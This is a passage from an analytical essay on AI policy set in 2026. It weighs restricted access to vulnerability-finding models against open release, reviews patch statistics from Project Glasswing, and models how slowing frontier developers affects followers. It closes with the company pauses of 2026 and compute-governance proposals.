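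Controlled access is more often the best option when there is more opportunistic misuse. It is best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the quarter with the least such misuse, and in 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Assumptions about the ordinary benefits of access, such as privacy and competition, affect the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed does, so two people who agree on how fast attackers will catch up can reasonably disagree about whether to publish a model.

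Safeguards that a skilled user can remove still have some value in this model, because they stop many opportunists. They also hinder legitimate users, so a developer has to weigh the two effects.

Several of the model's assumptions fit the events of 2026 badly. One is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both groups could download it on the same day. Another is that access is all or nothing, but GLM-5.3 was reportedly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Two others are that the selected defenders never leak the AI model and that nobody installs a faulty fix. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what a developer needs to measure than for predicting whether a given window will work.

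### Prevent the spread, or prepare for it?

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued for nonproliferation. They want states to keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors such as terrorists, as states already try to do with nuclear material. Their plan allows the frontier to keep advancing. Rival states would keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and would threaten to sabotage any project that sought outright dominance, in order to deter one another from seeking it.

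The argument is strongest for weapons that a few people could use to kill a great many. A model with millions of users may well reach someone who would use one, and it may be too late to build a defence afterwards.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that capable models may help such people but rejects the remedy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers", an approach she calls more realistic and less authoritarian. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes a buffer as the time society has to adapt after somebody first demonstrates a capability, usually at high cost, and before it becomes cheap and widely available.

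Falling costs help explain her view. A government that wants to keep a new capability scarce can start by supervising a few companies, but within a few years it might have to supervise everyone who could rent $100,000 worth of computing. That would require much more intrusive surveillance, and one mistake would still be enough to let the capability spread.

In the first months after a breakthrough, supporters of the two positions may recommend the same thing. Either side could have approved of holding back Mythos Preview while a few companies patched their software. But once the capability gets cheap, supporters of nonproliferation would tighten the controls, while Toner would expect the controls to fail and want the defences to be ready.

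The weakness of Toner's approach is that some defences, such as a new encryption standard or preparations for an engineered virus, may take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts. Adaptation would then work only if someone first lengthened the buffer, and the best way to do that may be the kind of control Toner wants to avoid.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, go further and favour resilience with open access. They think nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, while many independent defenders with good tools would make society harder to damage. They would put more of the defence where attacks take place, for example in filters that catch fraudulent emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues also argued in 2024, in a paper that Commey discusses, that the risk of an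 open model should be judged against what people could already do with available substitutes.

This test works well for a model that resembles several already online, but it is less reassuring for the first open model with a new capability. Commey points out that more users do not automatically mean more protection, because a defender who downloads a model still has to use it.

A government can prepare for misuse while still restricting capabilities. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present adaptation as a complement to such limits. They suggest looking for measures that help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or recover from it. Against an AI-assisted break-in, a hospital could remove an old server from the internet, detect an intruder on the rest of its network, and restore lost records from a backup. These steps also protect the hospital against hackers who don't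 use AI, so they are worth taking even if people disagree about how long the next buffer will last.

### Thousands of flaws and hundreds of patches

By late May 2026, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Outsiders could not check most of the partners' totals, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

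Anthropic also searched open-source software for vulnerabilities itself, and it publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which is the source of the November numbers. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May numbers to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
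| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

These totals also give a rough estimate of m, the defenders' speed in Commey's formula. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, more than five months later only 39 per cent would have been fixed, which implies an m of about 1.1 a year. With a six-month window and attackers at the baseline rate, defenders would finish first about a third of the time. The true rate could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic misses some patches and later found that many of the reported flaws were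 duplicates.

A simple count also understates the benefit, because maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. By late May they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average probably covers only flaws already patched, so it is of little use for estimating how long the hundreds still unpatched will take.

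Finding possible software flaws is now faster than checking them. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had checked by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Some maintainers had already asked it to send reports more slowly. Since at least May, Anthropic has also sent unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. This speeds up disclosure by shifting the checking to the maintainers, who are often unpaid.

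### How good are the findings?

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives the harshest assessment. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVEs, the entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent of those published in 2026. Garrity counts only 217 fixes, a number that rose by just 15 between early September and early November.

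The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, and the 629 comes from its dashboard. VulnCheck had pointed out a similar mismatch in September, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The ledger is probably missing many fixes, since Garrity traced twice as many CVEs to Anthropic as the ledger has fixes. But Anthropic asks the public to trust its numbers, so it should make the two records agree.

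A jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting many flaws twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a flaw that the company had already recorded itself. Garrity also takes the jump as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but that reading seems wrong.

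Anthropic reports that 94 per cent of the findings its outside reviewers checked were real. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so the share of useful reports is lower. Two small samples of unreviewed findings gave different results. In a check of 97 results from Anthropic's new scanner, 85 were fit to report, 11 were duplicates and one was an error (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 were not security flaws and another six were real but minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Experts have searched curl's code for years, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most projects.

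In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched even by June, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, restricting it did little to delay attackers, since they could have used another model. Mozilla's results are evidence that Mythos Preview was better, although new code in the newer version of Firefox or a more thorough search by Mozilla's engineers could also explain them.

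### Faster fixes inside companies

Companies that repair their own code have moved faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Some of the defensive work therefore didn't depend on privileged access.

Microsoft, one of the Glasswing partners, fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed 1,407, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that the company credits AI-driven searches for the increase. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 more in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100. These numbers are the best evidence that a large company used the time. They don't show which model found which flaw, so we can't attribute all the fixes to Glasswing.

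OpenAI opened Daybreak in May with tightly controlled access, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its accounts of the programme describe projects and single discoveries but give no running total of patches. One of these projects, Patch the Planet, helps open-source maintainers turn findings into fixes, and OpenAI says more than 30 open-source projects have signed up, including curl and the programming language Python. OpenAI also says that a security firm working on Patch the Planet set up a testing laboratory in less than a day, a job the firm estimates would normally take several weeks. OpenAI reports that its own researchers used a Daybreak model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. These examples show that the tools can save experts time, but not how many users are safer as a result.

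### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer publishes a fix, but the company warns that users may not have it yet. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's.

Plex, a program for streaming films from one's own computer, is a recent example. Its developers fixed four flaws in early August, but attackers were still using the flaws in October to install cryptocurrency-mining software, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. An AI company that had given Plex early access to a hacking model would have counted the August fixes as a success.

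Large numbers of fixes are harder to install. A company that receives 1,400 Microsoft fixes in one month has to test them before it can safely install them. Attackers will ignore most of the flaws. In November Hackaday reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed only about 200 of the year's roughly 95,000 new CVEs as exploited. A small organisation can reasonably start with the flaws on CISA's list, but CISA can add a flaw only after somebody notices an attack, which is too late for the first victims.

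### Have AI-assisted attacks increased?

Attackers have used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. A low number is also the intended result of early disclosure, since attackers have less use for a flaw that defenders have already fixed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which flaws attackers would have found on their own.

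Most reports of attacks describe single cases. In October, somebody tried to exploit a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, four days before its developers published a fix. Amazon, which recorded the attempt, could not tell how the attacker had learned the details so early. Another campaign then used the flaw to take over 24 firewalls, including two at an organisation linked to the US government. According to Hacktron, investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

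Hacktron, a security company, tested whether models could adapt this exploit to a new target. Frontier models did so within hours, but the open models it tested failed. This agrees with Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. In October, two months after GLM-5.3 appeared, restriction may therefore still have been delaying people who relied on downloaded models. It would not have stopped an attacker who got a hosted model to adapt the exploit.

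In November attackers exploited a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. One group left a backdoor that appeared to have been written with AI. Investigators can sometimes recognise code that a model wrote, but they can't easily tell whether a model chose the target or found the flaw, and they will miss AI use that leaves no trace. A rise in known cases could mean that attackers are using AI more, or that investigators have become better at recognising it.

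OpenSSH's developers have noticed that when an AI tool finds a security bug, another researcher often finds the same one soon afterwards. If attackers' tools also tend to find the same bugs, fixing the ones that defenders' models find first should remove many that attackers would have found next. Frequent rediscovery also means that a bug won't stay secret for long while its fix waits for the next scheduled version. The OpenSSH team now plans to publish fixes more often.

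## Whether slowing the frontier slows diffusion

Defenders would also gain time if dangerous capabilities appeared later. If the lag between leaders and followers stayed the same, a capability that took the leaders a year longer to develop would reach everyone else a year later. But followers that learn from the leaders have less to learn when the leaders slow down, so the lag would change.

### A follower that learns from the leader

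Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. The second part covers every route from published papers to distillation. If the follower's own research adds a points a month, the fraction is d and the gap is G, then

follower's speed = a + d × G

A wider gap gives the follower more to learn, so it moves faster. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles where the two speeds are equal:

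G = (v − a) / d

Gan measures the leader's advantage in two ways. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped completely:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the frontier's recent speed. Each month, the follower gains 0.5 points from its own research and closes a tenth of the gap by learning from the leader (both of the follower's numbers are invented). The gap settles at 7.5 points, where the follower learns 0.75 points a month from the leader and keeps pace. The lag is then 7.5 / 1.25, or 6 months. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 9 months to catch up, longer than the lag, because it learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks and near the end gains little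 more than the 0.5 points a month from its own research.

### Restricting the flow or slowing the leader

A government could make it harder to learn from the leader (a lower d), make the follower's own research harder (a lower a), for example by restricting chips, or slow the leader (a lower v). The table shows the effect of halving these one at a time. The last column shows when the follower reaches a capability 30 points above today's frontier if the change happens now.

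| Change | Gap settles at | Lag | Catch-up time after a halt | Follower's long-run speed | Follower reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points | 6 months | 9 months | 1.25 a month | Month 30 |
| Follower learns from the leader half as fast | 15 points | 12 months | 18 months | 1.25 a month | Month 35 |
| Follower's own research is half as fast | 10 points | 8 months | 16 months | 1.25 a month | Month 32 |
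| Leader advances half as fast | 1.25 points | 2 months | 2 months | 0.625 a month | Month 50 |

In this model, restrictions slow the follower at first. As the gap widens, the follower has more to learn, and it speeds up until it is moving as fast as the leader again. Restrictions therefore lengthen the lag, but the long-run pace of diffusion still depends on how fast the frontier advances.

Slowing the leader affects the follower gradually. The follower still gains nearly 1.25 points in the first month, and over the first year it gains about 12 points instead of 15. For a capability only 5 points above today's frontier, halving either the leader's speed or the follower's learning rate delays the follower from month 10 to about month 13.

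Slowing the leader also cuts its lead from six months to two. That would matter more to a government worried about a rival state than to one worried about criminals.

If the leader slows below the follower's own research speed of 0.5 points a month, the follower eventually overtakes it. At 0.4 points a month, the leader would lose its lead after about 21 months, and the follower would then advance the frontier at 0.5. Slowing the leader therefore can't keep the frontier's long-run pace below the follower's own speed.

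The results for restriction assume that a follower can always learn more when it is further behind. This may be wrong, because a follower short of chips may be unable to use everything it learns. If it could never gain more than 0.6 points a month from the leader, its top speed would be 1.1 points a month, and it would fall further behind every month. Restriction would then reduce the pace of diffusion as well as lengthen the lag. A complete cut-off would also do both, because the follower would have only its own progress of 0.5 points a month.

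The same model can represent a leader that keeps advancing but releases its models later. If the follower learns only from released models, delaying releases by another six months adds six months to its lag behind the leader's best internal model but doesn't change its lag behind the models on sale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly concludes that release delays would probably sustain the true American lead and might widen it. The benefit is smaller if followers also learn from spies, recruits or gossip, because delaying a release doesn't block those routes.

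### What Gan concludes about a pause

Gan studies a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He takes his main inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China is about four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, and learning from the leader accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

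The 81 per cent figure comes mostly from the AI Futures Project's two judgements, not from measurement, and it changes a good deal when they change. In the simple version of the model, with catch-up still at 12 months, a lag of four months implies 94 per cent and a lag of eight months implies 58 per cent. Gan says that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates.

In that scenario, a leader can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Halving the rate at which the follower learns would add 2.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months. Gan therefore agrees with supporters of export controls and better security that these measures give a leader more room to slow down.

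But slowing down at the wrong time can make matters worse. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe gets too high. The rule lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the world's from 80 to 97 per cent. It causes most of the delay late in the period, when models are most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up. The percentages depend on chosen inputs and matter less than this mechanism, but any plan to slow one country alone would have to deal with the risk of a less careful follower catching up.

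A longer pause would require the follower to stop too. Even then, both countries would keep accumulating chips, so the later the follower broke the agreement, the faster it would catch up. Its catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the capability gap stayed the same. The leader would have less time to notice cheating and respond as the pause went on, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

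### How much do Chinese developers depend on American ones?

If Chinese developers get most of their progress from American ones, slowing the Americans slows both. *America First* points out an apparent tension between the usual American claims that Chinese laboratories copy American models and that China would take the lead if America slowed down. Both claims can be true only if the Chinese laboratories' own research is fast enough to take the lead from a slowed America.

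The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers depend on frontier models. It says that distilling from these models gives them faster and larger gains than they would make independently, and saves their scarce computing power. Once one Chinese company has made these gains, others can distil from its model.

A developer's reply, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)*, says that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point before reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Cutting off access to Claude would not affect the reinforcement learning much. DeepSeek's R1 research showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies already pay experts, but copying from a model is much cheaper.

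In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) said that distillation clearly helps but that several other factors matter at least as much. She warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

Much of this dispute concerns distillation, which is only one part of d. ChinaTalk calls all the routes together "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely.

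If the frontier slowed, followers might struggle to make up for what they now learn from leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that companies with a lot of computing power developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, and finds no reason to expect laboratories with less to innovate much faster. However, learning from a leader also takes research skill. Interconnects suggests that one area where Chinese laboratories are innovating is how to use another model's answers. A shortage of chips or researchers could therefore reduce both what followers learn from leaders and what they discover themselves.

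Measured lags can't show whether slowing the frontier slows diffusion. The three followers below all trail the leader by 7.5 points, which is six months of progress at the leader's pace of 1.25 points a month.

| Own research, points a month | Fraction of the gap closed each month | Share of progress learned from the leader | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 15% | 90% | 15 months |
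| 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 9 months |
| 0.875 | 5% | 30% | 7 months |

A leader could slow down by up to 90 per cent and still always stay ahead of the follower in the top row, but by only 30 per cent with the follower in the bottom row. ChinaTalk's estimate is also compatible with a wide range of values for the share of the frontier's progress that Chinese developers would make on their own. If losing the ability to follow closely would add seven months to their lag over one year, that share would be about 40 per cent. If it would take two years to add seven months, the share would be about 70 per cent.

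ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect, which also limits the damage from lost sales. The conclusion is plausible for a moderate slowdown, but the evidence is too weak to show how much a government could safely restrict developers.

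### The pauses of 2026

A real slowdown would be a better test than any of these estimates, and several companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

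Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI had resumed training by 17 November, so the second pause lasted at most about eight weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began arguing in September that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*,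 reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

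On the index Raschka used, followers' lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but slowing the frontier may not be the reason. Raschka counted the 64 days from the release of Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, before OpenAI's longer pause, so that pause cannot have changed the starting date. American companies also kept releasing models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Fable 5.2 scored well above Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model from Anthropic's delayed training run would probably not have been ready by December even without the delay.

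The pauses were also too short to show up clearly. If every leader in the illustrative case stopped for six weeks, the gap would shrink by 1.6 points, from 7.5 to 5.9, but Epoch's uncertainty range for a single open model, Kimi K2.6, was 11 points wide. And the leaders did not all stop together, so when one company paused, another could still advance the frontier.

The clearest claim that a company lost some of its lead by waiting comes from Amodei. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. But he was describing one company's delayed release while rivals continued their research, so his remark is little evidence of what would happen if all the leaders slowed down.

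People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it would have to last. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require international coordination. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

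### Losing the ability to slow down

Waiting for a larger lead has a drawback if the means of building advanced AI spread in the meantime. More chips and better methods let followers advance faster on their own, and slowing the leader cannot slow diffusion below that pace. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to stop dangerous development even if they all wanted to.

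Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, starts from a possible international agreement in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rivals check compliance. Such an agreement would be practical only while inspectors can find most of the chips and building a dangerous model takes a great many of them.

Both conditions could disappear. Smuggling and ordinary sales put chips in places where nobody tracks them. Developers are learning to spread one training run across several distant sites, each of which might be too small to attract attention. As algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and also restrict some research. Barnett considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

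Releasing a dangerous model would be worse, because a small cluster can run a frontier model even though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Governments would then have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere. Even an unreleased model creates a problem, because its developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy.

A policy that restricts diffusion while the leaders continue could keep a dangerous model away from the public for years, but the model would still exist. If it could automate AI research, a thief or the developer itself could use it to build something worse. If Barnett's last point is right, governments that want to keep the option of stopping must slow the frontier as well as the spread.

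The paper is less convincing about timing. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise the last chance to act, and concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would apply in any year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up now. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and very few factories make the best chips, so governments still have some ability to act.

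Several of Barnett's proposals would be useful even to governments that never want a pause. Tracking chips would help enforce the existing export controls, and requiring developers to report new capabilities would give defenders earlier warning. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and offering them rented computing instead. This would keep the hardware where governments can find it, but those buyers would lose some privacy.
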